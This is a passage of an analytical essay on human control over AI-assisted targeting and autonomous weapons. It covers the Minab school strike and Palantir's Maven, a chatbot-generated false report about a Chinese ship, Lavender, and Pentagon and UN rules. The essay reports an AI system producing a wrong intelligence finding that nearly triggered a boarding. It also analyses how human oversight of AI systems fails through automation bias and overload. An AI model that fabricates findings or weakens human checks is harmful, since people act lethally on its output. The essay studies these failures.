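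Several checks might still have saved the school. Pentagon teams had come to review the risk to civilians routinely, though this was not compulsory. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's department had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site. American doctrine also includes optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone requested this vetting, although a former intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

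CNN's sources also said, according to Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

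### Whether the software nominated the school

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that people had made the fatal mistake. Its sources, including former officers familiar with how the United States chooses targets, thought that the compound had probably been on a list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would also have looked at it in the last day or two before the strike. They said AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets.

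In the later Bloomberg account, the software played a larger part. Officials involved in the investigation said that staff fed the site into Maven under its old military label, along with other potential targets, and that it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Their account deserves more weight than that of former officers describing the usual procedure. But "emerged" is too vague to establish whether the program ranked the school highly or whether staff had already decided to strike everything in the compound and used Maven to organise the work.

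According to a credible report, the school was entered into the software and came out on a list of recommended targets, but nobody has shown publicly that the software nominated it. Neither account suggests that Maven mistook a school for a base. People had labelled it a base years earlier, and the label was already wrong when the software received it.

Maven may also have contributed because, according to the officials, some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both claims could be correct, because software can work as specified while its users wrongly assume that it checks the intelligence, and so nobody checks it.

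This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the targeting systems did carry warnings. Perhaps the warnings stayed in the older databases and did not appear on the screens that staff used, so the approvers lacked information they thought they had. Commanders may instead have seen the warnings and overridden them.

### Changes to Maven

Palantir has since added a check to Maven similar to the one the staff had assumed it performed. The software now re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. In September, Bloomberg also reported that Central Command had made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added public data on where civilians are, according to a Russian summary on 72news.ru, *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*.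 Some defence officials and experts privately warned that a repeat of Minab remained quite likely.

The new data sources seem more valuable than the extra review. A second check of the same outdated database would still have shown a naval facility, whereas a public business listing would have shown a school. Staff who know the software checks for stale data may also check less themselves, as Parasuraman's volunteers did with a steadily reliable routine.

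### The Chinese ship

In another case from the spring of 2026, people found the error in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account, which relied on four sources, one of whom said the incident "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in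 the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

The officials had real control over this operation because they had the authority to stop it, enough time to investigate and a way to recall the aircraft. But they used that control very late, and the standard format had probably made the report look more reliable than it was. In that format, a chatbot's answer looks like the work of an analyst who has checked it, so a commander may be less likely to question it than if they saw it on the chatbot's screen.

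Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. If the analyst had nothing that contradicted the chatbot, the analyst failed to look for evidence rather than discounting it. The public also can't tell whether officials regularly stop such reports or were lucky to catch this one. Intelligence experts told CNN that the American government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

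### Effective autonomy or old mistakes made faster

On one reading of these cases, the whole chain is effectively autonomous because the software recommends a target, an officer approves it without examining the evidence, and a weapon strikes it. The officer's approval would then add no more judgment than a gun operator's button press during a mass raid. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure.

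The other reading is that these are familiar failures of intelligence and command, which software has made faster. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases used to check targets lacked its correct location. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the target. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident without knowing. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

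These readings partly answer different questions. Belgrade and Minab show that people can introduce a wrong entry, but effective autonomy depends on whether the people who approve the strike could have stopped it. A familiar human error can pass through a chain in which nobody exercises judgment, while a careful officer can catch a new kind of error made by software, as happened with the ship.

If the allegations about Lavender are true, its use comes closest to effective autonomy. The program selected individuals from a large population, and the officers' check did almost nothing to verify that it had selected the right ones. Commanders still controlled the policy, since they decided to use the list and accepted its error rate. But accepting a list in advance is like switching a Phalanx to veto mode, because the machine still selects the particular targets.

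Minab fits the second reading better on present evidence. People created the false label, cut the teams that might have questioned it and demanded a very large attack at short notice. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also knew that some of the records were out of date. Someone who overrides a warning to save time has exercised control, however badly. Reports that some staff relied too heavily on Maven support the first reading, but it isn't known whether those staff were involved in targeting the school.

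### The records that would decide

Records of approvals alone would not settle this. Investigators would need to know what reached the approvers and what they did with it.

| Record | Suggests effective autonomy | Suggests an older kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal of the target | The software made it | Staff had chosen it already |
| Files that the approver opened, and for how long | Only a label, for a few seconds | The evidence, which the approver misjudged |
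| Warnings about the data | None reached the approver | The approver saw them and went ahead |
| Wrong recommendations refused | Hardly any | A substantial share |

The last row matters most and is the hardest to fill in, because someone has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong, including those that commanders refused. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards, because an armed force that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Comparable figures from before Maven would also be necessary, because a low refusal rate would mean less if officers had refused just as rarely when human analysts drew up the lists.

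Some of these records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for binding rules on such weapons, but if her account is accurate, investigators could not begin to fill in the table for those strikes.

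The unreleased report on Minab may already contain much of the answer. In October 2026 Congress was considering a provision that would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had said by then that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. The 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon had finished the report.

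## The argument for effective autonomy, premise by premise

Experiments and field cases give good reason to suspect that a weapon can pick its own targets while its manual describes an operator in charge. Turning that suspicion into an argument takes four premises and a conclusion:

1. A weapon system's class depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.
2. An operator can perform that role only with certain abilities and under certain conditions, such as attention, enough time and independent information.
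3. These can fail while the machine keeps acting.
4. When they fail, no person influences which targets the weapon engages.
5. The system therefore behaves as an autonomous weapon, whatever its label.

This conclusion is only about how the weapon behaves. A critic who wants the rules for autonomous weapons to apply needs the stronger conclusion that the weapon actually *is* an autonomous weapon system while its operator is failing. Much of the dispute is about whether the premises support that stronger conclusion.

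Part of that conclusion is already official for a gun in veto mode, because the Pentagon's Directive counts such a gun as autonomous. When its operator fails, the gun loses its supervision. For weapons in approval mode, which officials class as semi-autonomous, the conclusion needs more support.

### Two meanings of "role"

The most damaging objection is that "role" changes meaning partway through the argument. The first premise is true of the Pentagon's definitions because they refer to the role officials intend the operator to have, but the fourth premise is about what the operator actually does. If the operator doesn't do what officials intended, their intention and the weapon's class stay the same, so the weapon is a malfunctioning semi-autonomous weapon.

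A swimmer in trouble is no better off at a pool whose lifeguard is asleep than at a pool with no lifeguard, even though the council still lists the first pool as guarded and would fix the problem by waking or replacing the lifeguard. Similarly, the modest conclusion holds despite the objection, because an aircraft is in as much danger from a gun whose operator approves everything as from a gun that needs no approval.

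The stronger conclusion, about the weapon's class, follows only if "role" means the role performed in the first premise too. The argument is then valid, but its first premise no longer matches the Pentagon's definition or the SAE's standard for cars, so it needs its own defence. Anyone making the argument must therefore either keep the official definition and draw a conclusion only about the weapon's behaviour, or defend a new definition to reach a conclusion about its class.

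The objection is weaker when failure is routine, because "malfunction" suggests a departure from normal operation. If a council posts one lifeguard to watch 2,000 swimmers, even an alert, trained and diligent lifeguard can miss most of the people who get into trouble. Nothing has malfunctioned, but calling the pool guarded is misleading from the start.

### What has to fail, and what has to continue

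The American delegation to the UN talks has said that reflexive approval involves little judgment, so it would be hard for an official to reject the second premise by saying that the operator's role is simply to press the button. A fairer objection is that most of the conditions come in degrees and nobody has established how many seconds or how much information is enough. Even so, some cases are clear, such as when an operator needs twelve seconds and has only nine.

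The third premise covers fewer failures than it seems to, because a gun that needs its operator's approval to fire stops when the operator falls asleep. It keeps firing only if the operator keeps pressing the approval button, whether from overload, misplaced trust or obedience.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a weapon that loses its link "fail-safe" if it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and "fail-deadly" if it may also attack new ones. A "fail-dangerous" weapon keeps to approved targets but may use limited force to defend itself. If a supervised weapon loses its link and goes on choosing targets, Scharre says it is "now" a fully autonomous weapon. He therefore accepts something close to the stronger conclusion in this case, where the loss of control is physical and the designers have decided in advance how the weapon will respond.

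### The choice to switch it on

The fourth premise looks false as it stands, because people always choose when, where and under what rules to activate a weapon. Heller, a professor of international law, makes the strongest form of this point in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that a weapon decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people have programmed into it. On this view, when a weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target.

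*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to military command. It distinguishes command, which includes making decisions and taking responsibility for them, from control, which means carrying them out. Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", in which a leader sets the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues think that demanding human control over capable robots amounts to micro-management, and propose "meaningful human command" instead. On this account, a captain who switches a gun to veto mode with sensible limits on speed and course has exercised command over every shot it fires.

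These are real choices, but they don't determine which target the weapon hits. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. Crews launch an American missile called HARM at a known or likely radar, so they can consider whether that particular radar stands in a town. A crew launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars across a wide area is acceptable in general. If the area holds twelve radars, three of them beside hospitals, the crew has accepted all twelve as possible targets without choosing which one to attack. If the area held just one radar, choosing the area would amount to choosing the target.

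Counting activation as the choice of a target would also leave the category of autonomous weapons nearly empty, because it would exclude the Harpy and almost any other weapon that a person switches on. The comparison with mission command has a similar problem. When a colonel orders a captain to clear a valley, the captain, not the colonel, chooses which house to attack and can answer for that choice. If a machine takes the captain's place, no person has made that choice.

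The premise should therefore say that no person influences which targets the weapon engages *beyond the limits set when somebody activated it*. Even with this change, the argument covers only complete failures, and overload or misplaced trust may often produce partial ones. The operator who caught 17 of 20 planted errors at a slow pace and two at a fast pace had lost most of their influence but still had some.

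### A class that changes with attention

If a weapon's classification depended on what its operator was doing, an inspector who visited at noon, when the operator was alert, would find a semi-autonomous gun, but the same gun would be autonomous at three in the morning if the operator was half-awake and approving every prompt. Officials could not specify in an export licence which kind of weapon it covered, and a commander might learn which rules had applied only after the gun had fired. Under the same rule, a washing machine would also seem to become autonomous whenever its owner went out.

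The washing machine example is the easier of the two to answer. Scharre describes a household thermostat as operating "fully autonomously" while nobody is at home, and an internet-connected one as supervised while its owner watches it on a phone and can adjust it. This isn't absurd, because he is describing how the thermostat operates at a given moment, and nobody needs a permit that depends on that description. The description also doesn't cover every unattended machine, since a gun in approval mode doesn't fire when no operator is there to approve.

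There is no similar answer about inspection. A rule about weapons has to apply before anybody fires them, so it needs a class whose membership doesn't change from moment to moment. Whether an operator is paying attention can be part of a weapon's current state, but it can't determine the weapon's class, just as a council can list a pool as guarded even when nobody is watching the water.

### Autonomy in degrees

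One way to handle partial failures is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Hepworth and colleagues report that the literature generally accepts autonomy as a spectrum, and that there is no agreed benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. UNIDIR also uses a spectrum, from remotely controlled machines to fully autonomous ones.

However, these spectrums mostly describe the machine, which stays the same even if its operator falls asleep. The argument needs a scale of human influence over what the weapon hits. Tests with planted errors could provide one, because the fewer errors an operator catches, the more the machine determines what is hit.

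Treating autonomy as a matter of degree describes the overloaded crew better than a choice between two labels does. It is harder to build rules on, because an official either sends a weapon for senior review or does not, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. That is manageable, since legislators already do the same with blood alcohol limits. Averages are harder to deal with, because an operator who is alert for 23 hours and asleep for one has a very good average but cannot protect anyone the gun wrongly fires at during that hour.

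### The role operators can foreseeably perform

Officials could instead classify the weapon in advance, based on the role that trained operators can foreseeably perform in the combat conditions it is meant for. Neither the manual's description of the operator nor one crew's poor performance on one night would decide the classification. If trials show that good crews approve 19 of 20 planted errors during a simulated raid, then the gun is autonomous in raids, because no person is selecting its targets. The classification would depend on how people perform, but it wouldn't change from hour to hour.

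This proposal has difficulties. One gun may face both quiet patrols and mass raids, so it would need a class for each use, much as the Phalanx already has one for each mode. An army that wants a lighter review has a reason to assume easy conditions. The enemy can also change the conditions, since jamming links and sending many targets at once are obvious ways to defeat a weapon that depends on its operator. A reviewer would have to treat those attempts as foreseeable.

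Three examples show how the official approach and these two alternatives differ. The first operator falls asleep at a veto-mode gun. The second sits at an approval-mode gun with orders to approve everything. The third is attentive and well trained, but works at a veto-mode gun that always fires one second before anyone could finish checking.

| Operator | Class by intended role | Degree of influence | Class by foreseeable role |
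|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep on one watch | Supervised | None until somebody wakes the operator | Supervised, unless the watch rota makes sleep likely |
| Ordered to approve everything | Semi-autonomous by design, autonomous in effect by order | None | Autonomous once officials can expect the order |
| Attentive but always a second late | Supervised | None over the first shot, perhaps some over later ones | Autonomous and unsupervised for the first shot |

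The objection about malfunction applies to an operator who falls asleep when the watch is short and officers pass the console regularly. One person falling asleep is then an exception, and it would be strange to reclassify every gun of that type as autonomous. But if the rota has one sailor watching a blank screen for 20 hours, the planners should expect sleep, and the gun has no supervisor for much of the night.

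An operator ordered to approve everything has not failed in the role, because the commander has openly changed it. A definition that takes orders into account already covers this case without any notion of effective autonomy. Reviewers may find the case harder, because they might approve the gun years before anyone gives such an order. They would then have to reclassify the gun when the order came, though the order would at least be dated and signed.

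The case of the late operator best supports the stronger conclusion, because nobody can affect the first shot even though the gun works and the operator does everything the manual asks. A reviewer could have discovered this with a timing test before the gun left the factory. The operator's influence over later shots depends on what the button does. If it halts the whole gun, pressing it late may still save the second aircraft, but if it cancels only one engagement, the operator will be a second late for the next one too.

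The foreseeable role is a better basis for classifying weapons than degrees of influence, because it can stay the same from one watch to the next and it separates cases that need different remedies. A navy can wake the sleeping operator and withdraw the order, but if the operator acts too late, it has to change the gun or admit that nobody supervises its first shot. If "role" in the first premise means the role people can foreseeably perform, the stronger conclusion holds for weapons whose operators predictably cannot do their part, and an unexpected lapse remains a malfunction. Degrees of influence are still useful for describing how a crew performed on a particular night.

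### How much damage comes before a correction

A weapon's damage potential matters much more to the people within range than its class does. Scharre uses the term for the harm a failing weapon could do before a person could correct it. This harm depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the delay between failure and correction, the weapon's speed of attack, the ammunition it carries and the area it can reach.

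Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars. HARM and Harpy exist, while the other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. All four could use the same seeker, and he supposes that they share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How freely it can search | Wrong targets it could hit before a correction |
|---|---|---|
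| HARM | About four and a half minutes of flight, with a narrow view | One, near the intended radar |
| Harpy | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks for approval each time | A wide area, but each missile goes to an approved target | Probably one, after which the operator can refuse the rest |
| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as its missiles allow |

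The seeker and the fault are identical throughout, so the differences come from how much freedom the weapon has and when a person can step in. A crew can stop launching Harpies once one goes wrong, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

To see how this comparison works when the person is only nominally in control, suppose a drone carries six missiles and has a fault that leads it to a new wrong target every ten minutes.

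| What the person does | Wrong targets hit, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Checks and refuses the first one | 0 |
| Approves the first, sees the wreckage and refuses the rest | 1 |
| Can veto, but realises what is happening after 25 minutes | 3 |
| Approves everything | 6 |
| Has no contact with the drone | 6 |

A weapon whose operator approves everything does the same damage as it would with no operator. Scharre accounts for this in a footnote, where he assumes that the person has enough information for an informed decision and is not giving "merely pro forma approval". He also compares a human supervisor to someone at the steering wheel of a self-driving car. An attentive driver adds real protection at low speed, but an inattentive one at motorway speed in dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control".

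If twenty such drones run the same faulty software and nobody checks their targets, they could hit 120 wrong targets between them. Scharre argues that people protect against this because they are idiosyncratic, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once. That protection depends on soldiers judging for themselves. If all twenty operators believe the symbol on the screen, they will all repeat the software's mistake. The 2003 shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 shows that people at several posts can share one false belief.

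Even so, a weapon whose crew has no influence over one shot may differ a good deal from a weapon with no crew. Scharre points out that people stopped the Patriot system after the shootdowns, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept making the mistake that destroyed the Tornado. The army had considerable influence over the system within days, even though the crew had little within seconds. Calling such a weapon effectively autonomous without saying over what period would hide that difference.

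### People as a backup

Designers often keep a person at the console in case the machine fails. UNIDIR argued that this backup is unreliable, using normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in a 1984 book. The theory is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators can't see or predict. In a tightly coupled one, a failure in one part directly affects the next, with no slack in which to intervene. Perrow held that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable over a long enough time, even if they are rare.

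His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. The emergency cooling system could not take over because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a second valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, and they made some mistakes in the meantime. They were awake and had working controls, but they couldn't correct faults they didn't know about.

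High reliability theory is the optimistic rival to normal accident theory. Its supporters believe that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe, and they cite aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control as examples. They think backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, but normal accident theory predicts that backups will also add unforeseen interactions, make faults harder to see and encourage people to take more risks.

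Relying on a human backup could lead to more errors than having none. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 targets. If an operator independently catches 90% of them, one gets through. Now suppose the army, counting on the operator, buys a cheaper machine that makes 50 errors in 1,000. An operator who still catches 90% lets five through, half as many as the first machine would make without an operator. But an overloaded operator who catches only 10% lets 45 through, four and a half times as many as the first machine would make without an operator.

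Normal accident theory is less helpful for estimating how often accidents will happen. "Inevitable in the long run" could mean every year or every thousand years, so a decade without an accident would not disprove it. Scharre himself reports a success that fits the optimistic theory. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when it began a strict safety programme. From then until 2003, when an admiral testified to Congress, it lost one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that every armed force could apply such standards to all its autonomous weapons. UNIDIR adds that safety competes with other military aims. For example, a commander planning a surprise attack may prefer radio silence to being able to watch a weapon and shut it down.

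Scharre and UNIDIR seem to disagree about what a person adds. UNIDIR treats the operator as one more source of complication. Scharre compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, because a required approval separates each attack from the next and so loosens the coupling. Both can be right, because veto mode adds a person without adding a pause, while approval mode adds both. The operator can use the pause to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't help if they approve by reflex.

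### Schwarz on moral agency

The argument so far treats the operator as someone who detects errors. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, asks whether the operator can still act as a moral agent. She describes a modern weapon that uses artificial intelligence as a network of sensors, data, software and people, which affects what the operator notices and which choices seem open. She therefore rejects the common assumption that the weapon is a neutral tool and its user remains in charge.

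Schwarz's account of moral agency draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To take responsibility for an act, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision through a process that is their own and free of undue influence. Schwarz identifies three limits that undermine this kind of agency.

The first is cognitive and includes automation bias, which she thinks grows as people come to treat the machine as the expert and themselves as novices.

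Operators may also lack the knowledge to question a system's output. Schwarz describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the background. An operator who saw only the answer "wolf" would not know that it was based on the snow. She also describes a program that learned to recognise cloudy skies instead of the tanks its makers intended, though UNIDIR calls a similar story possibly apocryphal. She argues that an operator may know a human commander's background and prejudices well enough to challenge an unjust order, but that a prejudice in training data is much harder to recognise.

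Her third limit is time. The machines are fast, and a system that predicts and recommends also creates a sense of urgency. Training might help with some of this, but frequent software updates can make an operator's understanding of the machine out of date.

Schwarz concludes that nobody can ensure the conditions for moral agency with such weapons and worries that soldiers will lose moral skills they no longer practise. She still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal safeguard because it preserves a minimum of human involvement.

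Schwarz's argument reaches further than the one about effective autonomy, because an operator can have a large influence on what a weapon hits without exercising moral agency. An operator might catch 17 of 20 planted errors by working through a checklist and never consider whether any of the killing was justified. With that much influence from the operator, the weapon is not effectively autonomous, but much of what Schwarz cares about is missing.

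One of Scharre's examples is evidence against any claim that screens and speed alone destroy moral agency. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb towards a reported radar in Serbia, using an infrared camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The crew was far away, in a hurry and looking at a screen, but they had to steer the bomb themselves, which kept them looking at the picture. No software had told them that the object was a radar. The example is therefore better evidence of how the division of work affects operators than of whether an operator who merely approves a computer's answer would have done the same.

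### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

Schwarz is right that nobody can guarantee the moral agency of an operator at a console, but the same is true of a soldier with a rifle. Heller builds his article on the soldier's limits. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an ideal person who sees accurately, reasons well, is not swayed by fear or anger, and reliably acts as intended. Decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat. Heller expects sensors and software to improve until autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have, and he would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

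The objection to these weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties and so makes it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

If he is right, effective autonomy might not be a problem. Human involvement has no value in itself, and an operator who overrules a better machine makes the results worse, as some of Douer and Meyer's students did. Anyone who objects to effective autonomy on safety grounds has to show that an operator able to do their part would have improved the results.

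But much of Heller's evidence also supports the argument for effective autonomy, which he might be expected to resist. The idealized soldier he criticizes resembles the operator described in a semi-autonomous weapon's manual, who calmly checks each target in the middle of a raid. If real people are as limited as he believes, the conditions for control will often fail, as the third premise requires.

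His optimism also depends on a forecast that machines will be good enough to work alone. A weapon that officials approved as semi-autonomous may never have had to meet that standard. Officials may have accepted 50 errors in 1,000 targets because they expected an operator to catch 45 of them. When the operator stops checking, the machine still makes 50 errors, and nobody catches them.

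## Consequences for weapons review, responsibility and design

The US Department of Defense decides how strictly to review a weapon largely by what it expects the operator to do. If the operator cannot perform that role in combat, the weapon may not have received a review it needed. Such failures also affect who has a legal duty to check targets, who is blamed when a target is wrong, and what engineers and commanders should change.

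### Which weapons need senior review

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through testing and a legal review. Under Directive 3000.09, some autonomous weapons also need senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

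The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four classes of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

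Both exemptions for supervised weapons cover only weapons that attack objects, so a sentry gun in veto mode that fires at people would need senior review.

| New weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires only on approval | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun in veto mode against missiles, on a crewed ship | No | Supervised defence |
| Gun in veto mode against people | Yes | The exemptions cover only objects |
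| Drone that hunts radars without supervision | Yes | No exemption fits |
| Software that recommends targets | No | The Directive covers only weapon systems |

The exemptions for guns on approval and guns in veto mode both depend on an operator. But the recommending software falls outside the Directive because the department applies it only to weapons.

The Directive requires senior review of some weapons but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, who was then responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense in 2023. It also doesn't cover early laboratory work or field experiments. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. That could mean that nearly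 every weapon fitted an exemption, or that the department kept the reviews secret. A Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

### When an exempt weapon's operator fails

Before formal development and again before fielding, officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt. After that, nothing in the Directive automatically triggers a review of the exemption if operators turn out to be unable to do their part.

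The closest thing to a safeguard is a duty on combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region. They must get specific approval before using an exempt weapon, or letting anyone modify it, in a way that falls outside its exemption. A commander who orders a crew to approve every prompt has arguably used the weapon outside its exemption, since the operator no longer selects any targets. But when a raid overwhelms the crew, nobody has ordered a different use. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how officials intend the weapon to function, and their intention hasn't changed.

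The department also requires monitoring, but the requirement is weaker for exempt weapons. For a weapon that goes through senior review, the reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime will detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. For all other weapons, the armed service that owns them must watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. An enemy who starts sending forty drones at a time instead of two has probably changed the surroundings enough to count, but this would lead to more tests, not a senior review. It is unclear whether a crew that has gradually stopped checking would count as a change. The weapons whose exemption depends on their operators therefore get less monitoring of how operators use them.

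The glossary lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a weapon's failure. Officially, then, an overwhelmed crew is a fault to reduce and does not change the weapon's class. This is defensible when such failures are rare. To cover predictable ones, the department could add a rule ending an exemption when tests or accidents show that crews catch far fewer errors than the original decision assumed.

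Even the existing monitoring may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors asked officials on ten military AI projects whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and three did not know. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

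The Pentagon has been making it harder to repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Speed matters because a base without a working defence is in danger every day. But it is unclear whether an overloaded crew counts as a material change, and an official with a deadline has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

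### The Directive in late 2026

President Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive. The department must then review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. Officials missed the deadline and were still revising the text in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. The 2023 text applies until they issue a new version.

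The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what will change. It asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (Associated Press, 2026). In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly similarly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target had full authority to refuse, and an operator also needs time, information and the other conditions for control.

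### What the UN talks decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Adevărul reports that American and Russian delegates pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day. It also reports that negotiators removed requirements that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack, that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that users take ethics into account.

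The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, read literally, excludes a gun whose operator presses a button by reflex, because even this nominal control counts as an intervention. The clause on checking targets would have partly closed this gap by creating a duty that an officer who approves a list unread does not meet. Without that duty, a government can more easily argue that any approval is enough.

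The clause, at least as Adevărul describes it, is open to a reasonable objection because it would have applied to missile defences as well as to strikes on houses, and nobody can check an incoming missile in the time available. A government could accept a duty to check planned attacks and still reject one that covered every weapon. A better clause might specify that a human intervention counts only if the person has enough time and independent information to refuse. Earlier in 2026, one delegation had asked for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

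At the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the proposal failed. On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. There will therefore be no treaty before 2028, and there may not be a binding one then.

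| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Red Cross | Binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest |
| United States | Against a commitment to binding rules; its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Russia | Against a commitment to binding rules |
| Israel | Against a commitment to binding rules |
| Ukraine | Supports a new protocol, or is at least open to one |

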